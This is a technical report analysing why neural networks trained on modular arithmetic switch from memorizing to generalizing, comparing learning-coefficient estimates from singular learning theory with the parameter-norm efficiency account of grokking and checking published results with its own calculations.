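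The figures above count only the loss of variance. The remaining terms cancel on average if the observed values contain the assumed amount of noise. If the values are exact, as in an arithmetic table, these terms favour the rule, and the crossing comes near 298. Counting each example a hundred times moves the crossing to about 205, and a million times to about 154. The crossing approaches λ_gen/c = 100 only as β goes to infinity (own calculation).

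The formula for N* is therefore correct in the zero-temperature limit of this model, but the model approaches that limit very slowly. Cullen and colleagues approximate small-batch gradient descent as sampling at a temperature that falls as the learning rate falls and reaches zero for full batches. Trained networks may therefore correspond to a β far above 1, but B still enters the comparison at any finite β.

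### Guessing as a third option

Uniform guessing has a free energy of N log p nats, plus a small term for the few weights that must be right. Smith and Le used the same baseline, which they called the null model. The approximate formula is not accurate enough to support the earlier comparison with guessing, which seemed to favour c = 1/2 over c = 1.

With λ_mem = N, the uncorrected formula gives memorizing a free energy of N log N. Guessing has a lower free energy as soon as N exceeds p, which for p = 113 is less than 1% of the table. At a training fraction of 30%, the free energy would be 31,600 nats for memorizing and 18,106 for guessing, so practically all of the posterior would lie on weights that don't fit the training data (own calculation). If λ_gen were larger than p, the network would pass from memorizing to guessing, and only then to the rule.

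With λ_mem = N/2, the formula fails in the opposite direction. At N = 1,000 it gives memorizing a free energy of 3,454 nats, against 4,727 for guessing. A counting argument rules this out for arbitrary answers. There are p^N ways to fill in the answers to N questions, and the probabilities that a Bayesian model assigns to them before seeing any add up to 1, so their average is p^(−N), the probability that guessing assigns to each. A model can therefore beat guessing by at least a nats on at most a fraction e^(−a) of all possible tables. Beating it by 1,273 nats is possible on at most one table in 10⁵⁵³ (own calculation). The answers in an arithmetic table follow a pattern, but a pure lookup table doesn't use it, so its free energy should be about the same as for random answers.

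The free energy can be calculated exactly for a lookup table with separate weights for each example. Suppose each example has its own p scores and the prior treats all answers alike. Averaged over the prior, each answer has probability 1/p, so the free energy of the whole lookup model is N log p, the same as for guessing (own calculation). This is log p per example, regardless of the dataset's size. Under a wide prior, most of this model's posterior lies on weights that fit the examples, so memorizing and guessing have nearly the same free energy at β = 1.

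Smith and Le's 2017 experiment agrees with the counting argument. They trained logistic regression, with 784 weights and one bias, on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With random labels and weak regularization, the model memorized all 800. But at every regularization strength, its Bayesian evidence (the probability it assigns to the labels after averaging over weights) was lower than that of guessing. With the true labels and suitable regularization, the evidence was higher than that of guessing. The evidence is easy to approximate for a linear model like this one, but Smith and Le could not compute it for deep networks, so their random-label result directly supports the argument only in the linear case.

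A lower temperature separates memorizing from guessing. Counting each example twice doubles the free energy of guessing to 2N log p. It hardly changes the free energy of a lookup table if the prior allows large scores, because counting an example again adds little loss when the table already fits it well (own calculation). Whether there is a distinct memorizing phase therefore depends on β as well as on N. A network trained to almost zero loss is nearer to the low-temperature case, where guessing is not a serious competitor.

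### Description length

Storing one answer takes log₂ 113 = 6.8 bits, regardless of which weights store it. The 3,830 answers in a training set of 30% therefore take about 26,000 bits (own calculation). Information theory also provides a second way to measure the complexity of the rule, which *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects to the learning coefficient.

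They consider a sender who wants to transmit N observations to a receiver who knows the network's architecture. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a description of a probability distribution and then the data, encoded to suit that distribution. The description has to be finite, so the sender and receiver agree on a grid of distributions, spaced so that every distribution the network can express lies within a small error ε of a grid point. The length of each description is minus the log of the distribution's share of the volume of weight space, so distributions that occupy more volume have shorter descriptions.

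A finer grid makes the description longer and the encoded data shorter. The best spacing is of order 1/N, because N observations cannot distinguish distributions that are much closer than that. Substituting ε = 1/N into the volume law gives an excess length of

λ log N − (m − 1) log log N + a bounded remainder,

compared with a code that uses the true distribution from the start. These are the same terms as in the free energy.

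The theorem supports a complexity term of λ_gen log N for the rule, but not λ_mem log N for memorization. Its λ belongs to the distribution that generated the data. The theorem requires that the network can express that distribution, that the observations are independent, and that every outcome has a probability above some fixed positive floor. An exact arithmetic table violates the last condition because wrong answers have probability zero, but letting the rule err with a small fixed probability would satisfy it. A memorizing solution does not describe the source of the data, so no such adjustment brings it within the theorem.

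Urdshals and colleagues also tested the link between λ and description length on models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a public family of language models. They rounded the weights to a limited number of levels and recorded the fewest levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, that number rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² of 0.98 or above). This is good evidence that the estimates rank checkpoints of the same model correctly.

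The absolute values, however, are unrealistic for large networks. Urdshals and colleagues derive (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight and estimate λ in the hundreds. With λ = 500 and 6.9 billion weights, this comes to less than a millionth of a bit per weight (own calculation). They list such unrealistic values among the problems with current estimates. Their derivation also makes the logarithm of the number of levels proportional to λ, whereas their plots show straight lines for the number of levels itself.

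In their account of phase transitions, more data favours solutions with a higher λ and a lower loss, because with many observations to encode, the lower loss saves more than the longer description of the weights adds. In the argument for N*, more data favours the solution with the lower λ, because there the rule is compared with memorization instead of guessing. Compared with guessing, the rule is the more complex solution with the lower loss, and it is favoured once λ_gen log N falls below N log p. A lookup table at β = 1 also has a free energy of about N log p, so the threshold is nearly the same whether the network memorizes or guesses below it. One can therefore derive a critical dataset size without assigning any learning coefficient to the memorizing solution.

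For the invented rule with λ_gen = 1,000, this corrected threshold is about 1,555 examples when p = 113. The uncorrected formula gives 1,000 with c = 1 and 2,000 with c = 1/2. The corrected threshold could still be far too low, because it omits the constant term in the rule's free energy, including any term B for selecting the rule.

The switch remains sharp. Near the threshold, each additional example changes the log-odds by about 4.1 nats, so the rule's share of the posterior rises from 1% to 99% within 2.3 examples. The threshold also still depends on p in roughly the same way. If λ_gen = 10p, it is 910 examples for p = 53, 1,790 for p = 113 and 3,180 for p = 211, or 32%, 14% and 7% of the table (own calculation).

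## Learning coefficients of memorizing and generalizing networks

Calculating the corrected threshold requires a value for λ_gen, and the original argument also holds only if λ_mem rises with every stored example. Researchers have estimated both coefficients for modular addition using Lau and colleagues' sampling method, which measures how much adding random noise to the trained weights raises the training loss.

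### Sampling around trained weights

The sampler draws weight settings w with probability proportional to

exp(−Nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

where L is the training loss and w* is the trained network. Lau and colleagues set the inverse temperature β to 1/log N. The constant γ is the strength of a spring that pulls the samples back towards w*. It replaces the small ball in the definition of λ, because it is hard to confine a sampler to a ball. The steps are as follows:

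1. Start at w*.
2. Draw a small batch of training examples. Move the weights a short way down the gradient of their loss, multiplied by Nβ, and a short way back towards w*.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every weight, with a variance equal to the step size.
4. Repeat this many times, discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the loss at w* from this average and multiply the difference by Nβ.

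Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training, so the method works on large networks.

In the quadratic bowl, noise at this temperature raises the average loss by 1/(2Nβ) along each curved direction, however steep the curve is. With d such directions the rise is d/(2Nβ), and multiplying by Nβ gives d/2, which is λ for the bowl. Directions that leave the loss unchanged add nothing. For other shapes, Cullen and colleagues derive λ − (m − 1)/log(Nβ), where m is the multiplicity, so the estimate is slightly low when m exceeds 1. They suggest measuring at several temperatures and extrapolating to remove this bias.

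The sampler uses only the N training examples, so it estimates the coefficient of the fixed-data loss, which is the version of λ in the repaired argument.

### Sources of bias

The recommended temperature is high for a network that has memorized a table. By the formula, the average loss of the samples exceeds the loss at w* by λ log N / N. With 40% of the table for p = 53, N is 1,124. If a memorizing solution has λ = N/2, the samples' average loss is 3.5 nats per example higher than the solution's, while uniform guessing among 53 answers has a total loss of 4.0 nats per example. Most of the samples would fit the training data little better than guessing (own calculation). An estimate from such samples describes a much wider region than the immediate surroundings of the memorizing solution.

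The spring causes a different problem. It restrains the weights most in directions where the loss has little curvature, so the estimator undercounts these directions. Suppose that r directions share a fixed total curvature T equally. The estimate is then

(r/2) · NβT / (NβT + γr)

instead of r/2. The table uses the sampling settings of Cullen and colleagues, Nβ = 30 and γ = 5, with an invented total curvature of 1,000 (own calculation):

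| Directions r | True λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 429 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,875 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,830 |

The estimate never exceeds 3,000, however many directions there are, so λ_mem could appear to level off even if it kept growing with N. Near this ceiling, the estimate mostly reflects the total curvature and hardly depends on the number of directions.

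Cullen and colleagues repeatedly estimated the learning coefficient of one trained network, changing only γ and the step size, and the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that estimates should be compared only when the sampler settings are the same, and that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult. A step size that is too large distorts the sampling, while one that is too small hardly moves the weights and gives an estimate near zero. Their runs took 700 steps per chain, including 100 that they discarded, but with their step size of 0.0001, a direction that only the spring restrains needs about 4,000 steps to settle (own calculation, with the step size defined as in the update rule of Lau and colleagues).

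The method also assumes that w* is a local minimum. If training has not finished, the sampler may drift to parameters with a lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative.

Tests on simpler models, where λ is known, are more encouraging. Lau and colleagues report accurate estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Lakkapragada tested a linear network with 100 inputs, a hidden layer of r units, and 100 outputs, for which λ = 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates had coefficients of 87.3 and −0.43, which are about 13% and 14% too small in magnitude.

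Lakkapragada also found estimates below the theoretical value for polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, and attributes this to the restricted range of inputs, because different coefficients can give the same function on a short interval. That can't be right, because two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical. A more likely cause is that each fit used 500 data points, which can constrain at most 500 coefficients. Also, x⁵⁰ never exceeds about 10⁻¹⁵ between −0.5 and 0.5, so the sampler could change the coefficient of x⁵⁰ enormously without visibly affecting the loss (own calculation).

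### Estimates for the rule and for random tables

In October 2023, Panickssery and Vaintrob applied the estimator to networks that had learned addition modulo a prime p. Their network turns each input number into a vector, passes the two vectors through separate linear layers, adds the results, applies a smooth nonlinearity and computes p scores. They used five primes, the largest being 53, and averaged over five networks for each prime.

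The estimates grew roughly linearly with p, with a slope of about 8. Panickssery and Vaintrob give 4p as the minimum effective dimension for a single trigonometric circuit in this architecture. Counting a sine and a cosine for each of the p inputs and each of the p answers also gives 4p (own calculation). Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that the sampler was exploring weights with at least two circuits. Every network they trained had learned at least four circuits.

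The number of circuits ranged from four to seven at p = 53 but made surprisingly little difference to the estimates, which stayed within about 10% of each other. To explain this, Panickssery and Vaintrob propose that the solutions for the separate circuits form surfaces in weight space that cross each other, and that λ at the crossing equals λ on a single surface. They expect this to hold only for a middle range of regularization, and note that several circuits together achieve a much better loss than this simple picture implies. Still, the result weakens one objection to a constant λ_gen, because λ_gen would not necessarily rise if more training data led a network to learn more frequencies.

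For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on random commutative operations, whose tables have the same entry for (a, b) and (b, a) but are otherwise arbitrary. The table size p was a multiple of 5, up to 40, and the training set contained 80% of each table. Up to p = 25, the learning coefficient estimates matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. For larger tables, the estimates stayed above those for modular addition but fit the quadratic less well.

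Panickssery and Vaintrob attribute this to the size of the network, whose parameter count grew only in proportion to p while the number of examples grew as p². They expect the quadratic growth to continue in larger networks. This is plausible because λ can't exceed half the number of weights, but nobody has tested it on these tables.

It is unclear whether these numbers are values of λ or of 2λ. The write-up describes the volume of low-loss weights as ε^(d/2) and calls d the learning coefficient, but the estimator of Lau and colleagues targets the whole exponent, d/2. If the numbers are values of d, the rule has λ = 4p and each memorized example adds 1/2 to λ, which matches the count of independent directions for one number per example. If they are values of λ, the rule has λ = 8p and each example adds 1.

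The simple formula for N* gives the same answer in both cases, because the factor of two cancels:

N* = 8p.

This is 424 examples for p = 53 (15% of the table) and 904 for p = 113 (7%). The factor doesn't cancel in the corrected threshold, which is the value of N at which λ_gen log N equals N log p. For p = 113, that threshold is about 610 examples if λ_gen = 4p and about 1,380 if λ_gen = 8p (own calculation).

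### What varied in the 2023 measurements

The match with 0.8p² is the best direct evidence that λ_mem grows in proportion to N, but Panickssery and Vaintrob never varied N alone. As p rose from 5 to 25, the number of examples rose from 20 to 500, and the number of possible answers and the size of the network also grew.

A formula without N can fit a quadratic curve just as well. Cullen and colleagues give a lower bound of p(2p − 1)/2 for memorizing networks. This is 95 at p = 10, where there are 80 training examples, and 613 at p = 25, where there are 500 (own calculation). Their network and loss function are different, so the bound is not a competing explanation of the 2023 data, but it shows that growth as p² need not come from the number of stored examples.

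Commutative tables also complicate the count. If the training set is a random 80% of the ordered pairs, most entries appear in both orders. For p = 25, the 500 training examples contain only about 308 different facts (own calculation). A network that had learned to ignore order could store each fact once and also answer many unseen pairs correctly. The estimate followed the number of training examples rather than the number of different facts, which suggests that the networks stored both orders separately, or that the estimate's agreement with the number of examples is partly a coincidence.

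A brief search of arXiv turned up no study that varies N at a fixed p and estimates λ for memorizing networks. Cullen and colleagues use 40% of the table as their baseline, and Lakkapragada trained 500 networks for p = 53 with the same fraction. The missing experiment would take little compute. One could fix p, the architecture and a random table, train on between 100 and 1,100 of its entries, and see whether the estimate rises by the same amount for each added example. Nβ should also stay fixed, because the recommended value, N/log N, grows with N and so changes how strongly the spring suppresses weakly curved directions.

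The evidence for a constant λ_gen is indirect too, but somewhat better. Cullen and colleagues also found a linear relation between p and the final estimate. If the training fraction was the same for every prime, N grew by a factor of 5.3 between p = 23 and p = 53, while a coefficient proportional to p would have grown by a factor of only 2.3 (own calculation). If each training example had added to the coefficient, the relation would therefore have curved upwards, unless the addition was small or the estimator did not detect it.

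### Formulas for quadratic networks

The quadratic network of Cullen and colleagues is simple enough to analyse by hand. It has 2p inputs (one for each possible value of a and of b), K hidden units and p outputs.

In the generalizing solution, each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so one of the 3p directions has no effect. With K hidden units, the remaining 3p − 1 directions per unit give a generic learning coefficient of K(3p − 1)/2.

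The memorizing formula, (p/2)·min(l, K), counts only the p outgoing weights of each unit. It depends on N only through l, the number of independent directions that the hidden features span on the data.

For modular addition one can determine l exactly. A hidden unit that receives x from a and y from b produces (x + y)², which contains the product 2xy. Products of this kind can be combined to give any function on the table, so l equals the number of distinct examples considered. This gives

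λ_mem = (p/2)·min(N, K)

on a training set of N examples (own calculation, ignoring a small correction because the loss subtracts averages). For p = 53 and K = 1,024, each example adds 26.5 until λ_mem levels off at 27,136. The baseline training set has 1,124 examples, so it is already past this point.

The cost per example is far higher than in the 2023 estimates because squared error fixes all 53 scores.

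### Comparing the coefficients at p = 53

The table below gives the formulas' values for p = 53, K = 1,024 and N = 1,124, to compare with the claim that the generalizing solution is simpler. The third row is this report's own calculation, which lets both layers vary and counts 53 constraints per training example.

| Solution | Weights allowed to vary | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower bound | outgoing | 2,783 |
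| Memorizing, upper bound | outgoing | 27,136 |
| Memorizing, training examples | both layers | about 29,800 |
| Generalizing, generic formula | both layers | 80,896 |

By these numbers, the generalizing solution is about three times as complex as the memorizing one, the reverse of what Cullen and colleagues set out to explain. Part of the difference comes from counting 158 directions per hidden unit in the generalizing formula but only 53 in the memorizing formula.

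The generic value is also too high for this task. The full table has 2,809 entries with 53 scores each, or 148,877 numbers in total. At most 148,877 directions can affect the fit, so the generic λ_gen is at most half that number, about 74,400. On the 1,124 training examples, the limit is about 29,800, the same as for the memorizing solution (own calculation).

The rule can still have a lower λ if it uses only K_eff distinct hidden units, which reduces the generic value to K_eff(3p − 1)/2. This is below 27,136 if K_eff is less than about 344, and below the published lower bound if K_eff is less than about 35. If both layers are also free on the memorizing side, the limit on K_eff is about 377 (own calculation).

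Such a compact rule exists. With squared error, an exact fit needs all 26 available frequencies, and eight squaring units are enough for each, for a total of 208 units. The formula then gives a λ of about 16,400 (own calculation). So the network can represent a generalizing solution with a much lower coefficient than memorization, at least before accounting for the 816 units this solution leaves unused.

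Idle hidden units can increase λ. Near the point where all of a unit's weights are zero, its effect on the loss is proportional to the squared length of its outgoing weights times the fourth power of the length of its incoming weights. By the volume law, one such unit adds at most about 26 to λ. The 816 idle units could therefore add at most about 21,400, which would be more than enough to raise the rule's λ to the limit of 29,800 and remove its advantage (own calculation). The real addition, which the effective-width formula leaves out, may be much smaller.

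Cullen and colleagues found that, at a fixed p, the final estimate of the learning coefficient grew in proportion to the network's width K, although networks of every width eventually generalized. They infer that a wide network does not simply contain a narrow network's solution plus redundant units. If so, K_eff grows with K, and extra width does not make the rule simpler relative to memorization.

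The same straight line would also appear if idle units each added a fixed amount to λ, or if the estimator were near its ceiling and the total curvature rose with width. By contrast, the estimates for the 2023 networks rose only slightly with size, and less than proportionally.

Neither result contradicts the premise that λ_gen is constant in N, since neither experiment varied N at a fixed p. But if λ_gen grows with width, it is a property of the trained network and can't be calculated from the rule alone.

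The measured values don't show whether 27,136 or 80,896 is closer to the true coefficient. With Nβ = 30, a coefficient of 27,136 would mean that the sampled networks had an average loss about 905 higher than the trained network's, whereas a network that gives the same output for every input has a loss of only about 0.5 per example (own calculation). Samples that far from w* would give no information about its neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as meaningful only up to an unknown scale, and look at how they change.

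### The estimate during training

The clearest change appears within a single training run. Cullen and colleagues trained their network on 40% of the table for p = 53, with 1,024 hidden units, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated λ peaked, then fell while test accuracy climbed. They found the same pattern for other values of p, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

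At about 1,124 examples, with the same sampler settings throughout, the estimate of λ is higher while the network memorizes than after it has generalized. This supports the ordering that the argument requires. Under the generic formula, λ would roughly triple instead. If the estimates reflect the number of independent directions, the trained rule must use well under half of the network's capacity.

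The estimates may partly reflect the total curvature of the loss, which Cullen and colleagues also measured. Total curvature and the estimated λ rose and fell together until the end of the grokking phase, as they would if the estimator were near its ceiling. Afterward, the estimated λ kept falling to a plateau while total curvature increased, which a ceiling effect alone can't explain. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as weight decay continuing to remove directions after the network has generalized, while the remaining directions become steeper.

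The peak is also harder to interpret than the plateau, because a network moving from memorization to the rule may not be at a minimum of the loss. Panickssery and Vaintrob had the same problem when they followed a p = 53 network through training. They got their best results by adjusting the temperature and restricting the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient. With these changes, their estimates tracked the test loss too, but they describe the measurements as an ad hoc extension of the method.

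The peak value of λ depends on the training procedure as well as the data. Cullen and colleagues found lower peaks with larger learning rates. Lau and colleagues saw a related effect in a much larger image classifier, where higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimates of λ, even when the training loss had fallen to almost zero. If the same holds for memorized tables, the complexity added per example, c, is not fixed, and two networks could store the same N answers with quite different λ_mem.

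Stan van Wingerden built on the 2023 experiment and found that the estimated λ closely followed the test loss through grokking, although the estimator used only training data. In singular learning theory, the expected excess test loss of Bayesian predictions is about λ/N. This formula doesn't fit a memorizing network. With λ between N/2 and N, it would give an excess of 0.5 to 1 nat, but a network that does no better than chance on 53 answers has a test loss of at least about 4 nats (own calculation). The theorem applies to models that have learned the true distribution, so it can't explain the high values before grokking.

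Another researcher repeated the experiment with half of the table as training data and plotted a simpler quantity, the length of the weight vector. It followed almost the same curve as λ, rising and falling with the test loss. In a transformer trained to perform linear regression from examples in its input, the two measures diverged during some later stages, with λ falling while the weights grew. But on modular addition they move together, so a falling λ isn't enough to tell an explanation based on the learning coefficient from one based on the size of the weights.

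## The parallel argument from parameter norm

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation based on the size of the weights, which has its own critical dataset size. They measure complexity by the parameter norm, the length of the vector of all the network's weights. Liu and colleagues had linked grokking to this norm a year earlier. Their networks generalized later when they started from larger weights, and did not generalize at all below a certain training-set size. Varma and colleagues offered a reason for that threshold.

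### Why weight decay favours efficient circuits

In their analysis, training minimizes the sum

L(w) + (α/2)·‖w‖²

where L is the average cross-entropy, ‖w‖ is the parameter norm and α is the strength of weight decay. Once a network fits its training examples, L on its own favours ever larger logits (the scores for the possible answers), but larger logits need larger weights, so the penalty rises. At a minimum of the sum, the two pressures balance.

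A circuit here is any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and its efficiency is the size of the logits it produces for a given parameter norm. If a network contains a memorizing and a generalizing circuit that both fit the data, training can lower the sum of the loss and the norm penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. Kaarel and Dmitry discuss why the generalizing circuit should be more efficient. It uses the same weights to raise the correct logit on many examples, while a memorizing circuit uses some of its norm for each example separately.

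Varma and colleagues illustrated the idea with a small simulation of two fixed lookup tables. One table stands for the rule and is correct on every input. The other stands for memorization and is correct on the training inputs but confidently wrong elsewhere. Training adjusts only the strength of each table. To produce a logit of 1, the rule needed a norm of 1 and the memorizing table needed a norm of 2. The rule also started out much weaker, so it grew slowly. The simulation produced an ordinary grokking curve, in which the rule began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorized answers. When the rule needed a norm of 4 instead, test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss. Efficiency determined which table dominated, and the rule's slow growth caused the delay.

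### Why efficiency cannot rise with data

Suppose one network trains on N examples with weight decay, and a second trains on the same examples plus one more. If the second network reached the same logits with a smaller norm, it would also be a better solution for the original N examples, and the first training run should have found it. If the first network already classifies the new example correctly, its weights don't need to change. Otherwise, the second network needs a larger norm.

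Varma and colleagues claim only that efficiency does not rise on average as the training set grows, because training may not find the most efficient network. For the most efficient network, efficiency never rises. Let P(N) be the smallest parameter norm at which the correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1 on all N training examples. An extra example adds a condition and removes none, so P(N) cannot fall (own calculation).

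As with λ, adding examples therefore makes the memorizing circuit less efficient but not the generalizing one. Memorizing should be very efficient with fewer than about five examples, so Varma and colleagues expect the two efficiencies to cross at some critical dataset size. They note that on a small table, even the complete set of examples might not reach that size.

The result has the same form as N* = λ_gen/c. If each stored example uses its own weights and adds q to the squared norm, then P_mem² = qN, and the two circuits are equally efficient at

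N = P_gen²/q (own calculation).

This argument compares two minima at a finite N. It doesn't need an expansion for infinite N, so it avoids the free-energy formula's problem with omitted terms. But the theory doesn't give values for P_gen or q, so it predicts that a threshold exists but not its location.

### Tests on one-layer transformers

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 113 with one-layer transformers. To measure efficiency, they needed networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They trained the memorizing networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. They trained the generalizing networks on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the logit norm lay in the trigonometric subspace, the part of the output that sums of cos(w(a + b − c)) can produce. They varied the random seed, weight decay and dataset size, and grouped the runs by the size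 of the correct logit.

The parameter norm rose with the number of training examples among memorizing networks with similar logits, but stayed flat among generalizing networks. This is the most direct evidence for the theory because it measures the quantity the argument is about.

One weakness of these measurements is that the generalizing networks all came from large datasets, so the flat line is not direct evidence about rules that a network might learn from small ones. Random labels could also exaggerate the parameter norm needed to memorize a real table, where a network can store the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a). This should matter little near the threshold, because with 1,500 random examples only about 12% have their mirror image in the training set (own calculation). The scatter between seeds is a bigger concern. Some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing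 ones, so the critical size must differ from run to run.

The second test was for ungrokking. Varma and colleagues first trained networks on the full table, then continued training them on subsets. In one set of runs they used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 examples, with ten seeds each. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. Final test accuracy dropped sharply from high to near zero as the subset shrank, and the curves of test accuracy against subset size were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay.

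Networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In these runs, the networks lost the rule without training on any new examples, because the smaller dataset no longer favored it. The experiment covered nine more tasks in modular arithmetic and permutation groups. Test accuracy fell below 100% in many of them, often to nearly zero, and for most of them the drop came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay.

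In the third test, Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy. The theory allows it near the critical size but does not require it, since training might instead settle on a single circuit. They trained 200 networks from random weights, ten for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. They chose sizes somewhat above their estimate of the critical size, because a network trained near the critical size can take millions of passes through the data to generalize. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and one of them settled at 83% test accuracy.

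Many other runs paused at middling accuracy before generalizing fully. In one run that Varma and colleagues picked by hand, trained on 1,532 examples, test accuracy stayed near 55% for ten million passes. Then the parameter norm suddenly fell and accuracy rose to 100%. They suspect the network had found a more efficient version of the rule.

Ungrokking is good evidence for a critical dataset size, but it does not favor the parameter-norm argument over the argument from λ, which also predicts it. Neither account easily explains why networks ungrokked at smaller dataset sizes than those at which they semi-grokked from random weights.

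### Norm versus volume

Two solutions can have the same learning coefficient but very different parameter norms. Suppose a network multiplies its input first by u and then by v, and the correct value of uv is 1. The settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 compute the same function, but their squared norms are 2 and 100.01. The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both, because the solutions form a smooth curve and the loss changes only when the weights move off it (own calculation).

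Weight decay resolves the ambiguity by pulling u and v towards equal size, so the efficiency theory is best read as comparing the lowest-norm version of each circuit.

Norm and λ also differ when weights act in parallel. Suppose the output is the sum of 100 weights and must equal 1. One weight can supply the whole value, for a squared norm of 1, or each can supply 0.01, for a squared norm of 0.01. λ is again 1/2 in both cases, since only the sum affects the loss (own calculation). Extra width can therefore lower a circuit's norm without lowering its λ. If it lowers one circuit's norm more than the other's, the norm threshold moves.

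With weight decay, both measures appear in the free energy. Treating the penalty as part of the loss gives

F ≈ N·(L + (α/2)·‖w*‖²) + λ log N.

If N = 1,000, α = 0.005, and two solutions with the same cross-entropy differ by 100 in squared norm, their norm terms differ by 250 nats. The solution with the larger norm would need a λ lower by 36 to compensate (own calculation). The norm matters even more at low temperature, because its term grows in proportion to the inverse temperature β, while the λ term grows only with log β. For a network trained close to a minimum with substantial weight decay, the norm should usually determine which solution is favored, and volume should matter only between solutions of nearly equal norm.

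### Does weight decay move the threshold?

Varma and colleagues predict that the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay. The factor α multiplies the penalty for both circuits, so it cancels in the comparison. This cancellation requires the logits of both circuits to grow with the same power of the norm. If the rule's logits instead grow with the square of its norm, and the memorizing circuit's logits only in proportion to its norm, the threshold would fall under weaker weight decay. Weaker decay allows larger logits, and the rule's norm has to grow less than the memorizing circuit's to produce them (own calculation).

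A 2026 model has this mismatch. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a network that predicts a label of +1 or −1. One core feature equals the label multiplied by a small number ε. There are also d nuisance features, which are random and useful only for memorizing. The network multiplies the core feature by a product of two weights, u·v, and gives each nuisance feature a single weight. With squared loss, the combined core coefficient at the minimum is

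θ = 1 − α/(εq),

or zero if this is negative. Here q measures how much of the training labels the nuisance features cannot fit, which is roughly 1 − d/N when weight decay is weak.

The network therefore ignores the core feature when N is below about d/(1 − α/ε). With d = 360 and ε = 0.01, this critical size is 360 examples for very weak weight decay, about 400 for α = 0.001 and about 720 for α = 0.005 (own calculation). Gning and Dohmatob ran the model with 400 examples. As their theory predicted, it reached 95% test accuracy with no or weak weight decay but failed with α = 0.001.

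The independence that Varma and colleagues found in transformers therefore does not hold in general. Their result still stands for the networks they trained, because Gning and Dohmatob's model differs from those networks. Above 360 examples, the model's nuisance features can no longer fit the training data exactly, so the competition between the two mechanisms is unequal.

Volume gives a more complicated prediction. In the Gaussian model used earlier to test the free-energy formula, the prior plays the role of weight decay, and a narrower prior means stronger decay. A lookup table then pays two costs for each stored example. One is the volume it loses by fixing a weight. The other combines the norm penalty with the remaining misfit. The table below keeps the data and the selection penalty B = 500 fixed and changes only the width of the prior (own calculation):

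| Prior variance, relative to noise | Volume cost per example | Norm and misfit per example | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 4.59 | 205 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.50 | 343 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 0.05 | 284 |

The threshold changes whether the prior is made narrower or wider than the middle value. A narrow prior penalizes stored values for their size, and a wide one penalizes them for the volume they use up. As β goes to infinity with the prior fixed, the threshold approaches λ_gen/c for any width. The overlapping ungrokking curves are therefore evidence against an account based on volume at ordinary temperature, but not against its zero-temperature form, which makes the same prediction as the efficiency theory.

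The cancellation of α may also be only approximate for the transformers, because they were trained with AdamW. This version of Adam shrinks the weights in a separate step, so it does not exactly minimize L + (α/2)·‖w‖².

When training steps are limited, the critical dataset size can appear to depend on weight decay even if the underlying preference between memorizing and generalizing does not. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) describes a sweep over addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with a fitted law in which the time to grok varies as dataset size to the power −2.04 and weight decay to the power −0.64. Under this law, with a fixed step limit, cutting weight decay tenfold would roughly double the smallest dataset on which a network groks in time (own calculation).

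In the same sweep, networks did not generalize below a sharp boundary near a weight decay of 1.0. The paper calls this suppression independent of training duration, but it counts a run as a failure if it hasn't generalized after 150,000 steps. Semi-grokking runs took millions of passes, so a 150,000-step limit can't establish whether these networks would eventually generalize.

### Grokking without weight decay

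Networks can grok without weight decay, as Power and colleagues had already reported. This should not happen if weight decay causes the preference for efficient circuits. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation and conclude that the explanation is incomplete. They suggest that something else also favours the rule, such as the implicit regularization of gradient descent, a tendency to find certain solutions even when the loss contains no penalty. The speed of the transition would then depend on the sum of this effect and weight decay, which would explain why weaker weight decay slows grokking but does not prevent it.

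The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the theory because, without an independent measurement of the implicit effect, almost any case of grokking without weight decay would be compatible with the theory. The reply also leaves open whether the implicit effect favours a small norm, a large volume or something else.

In the dialogue between Kaarel and Dmitry, Dmitry calls it a "persistent myth" that grokking on modular addition requires explicit regularization, and gives the DeepMind paper as an example. This is a little unfair, since the paper acknowledges the exceptions. His own networks often generalized without any penalty, and some designs with frozen layers did better without one. He suggests that a small initial norm can replace weight decay, because solutions with small weights are then closer to the starting point. However, he uses "grokking" for any sudden generalization, and most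 of his networks generalized before they had fitted half of the training data. His results therefore show that weight decay isn't needed to learn the rule, but they are weaker evidence about networks that memorize first.

Gning and Dohmatob give a proof for that case. In their model without weight decay, the nuisance weights settle quickly and give high training accuracy, while the core coefficient grows on a time scale proportional to 1/ε. Generalization arrives late because the useful feature is weak. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also explains the delay by comparing how long memorization and generalization take. These accounts concern timing, so they are compatible with a theory of which solution training eventually reaches.

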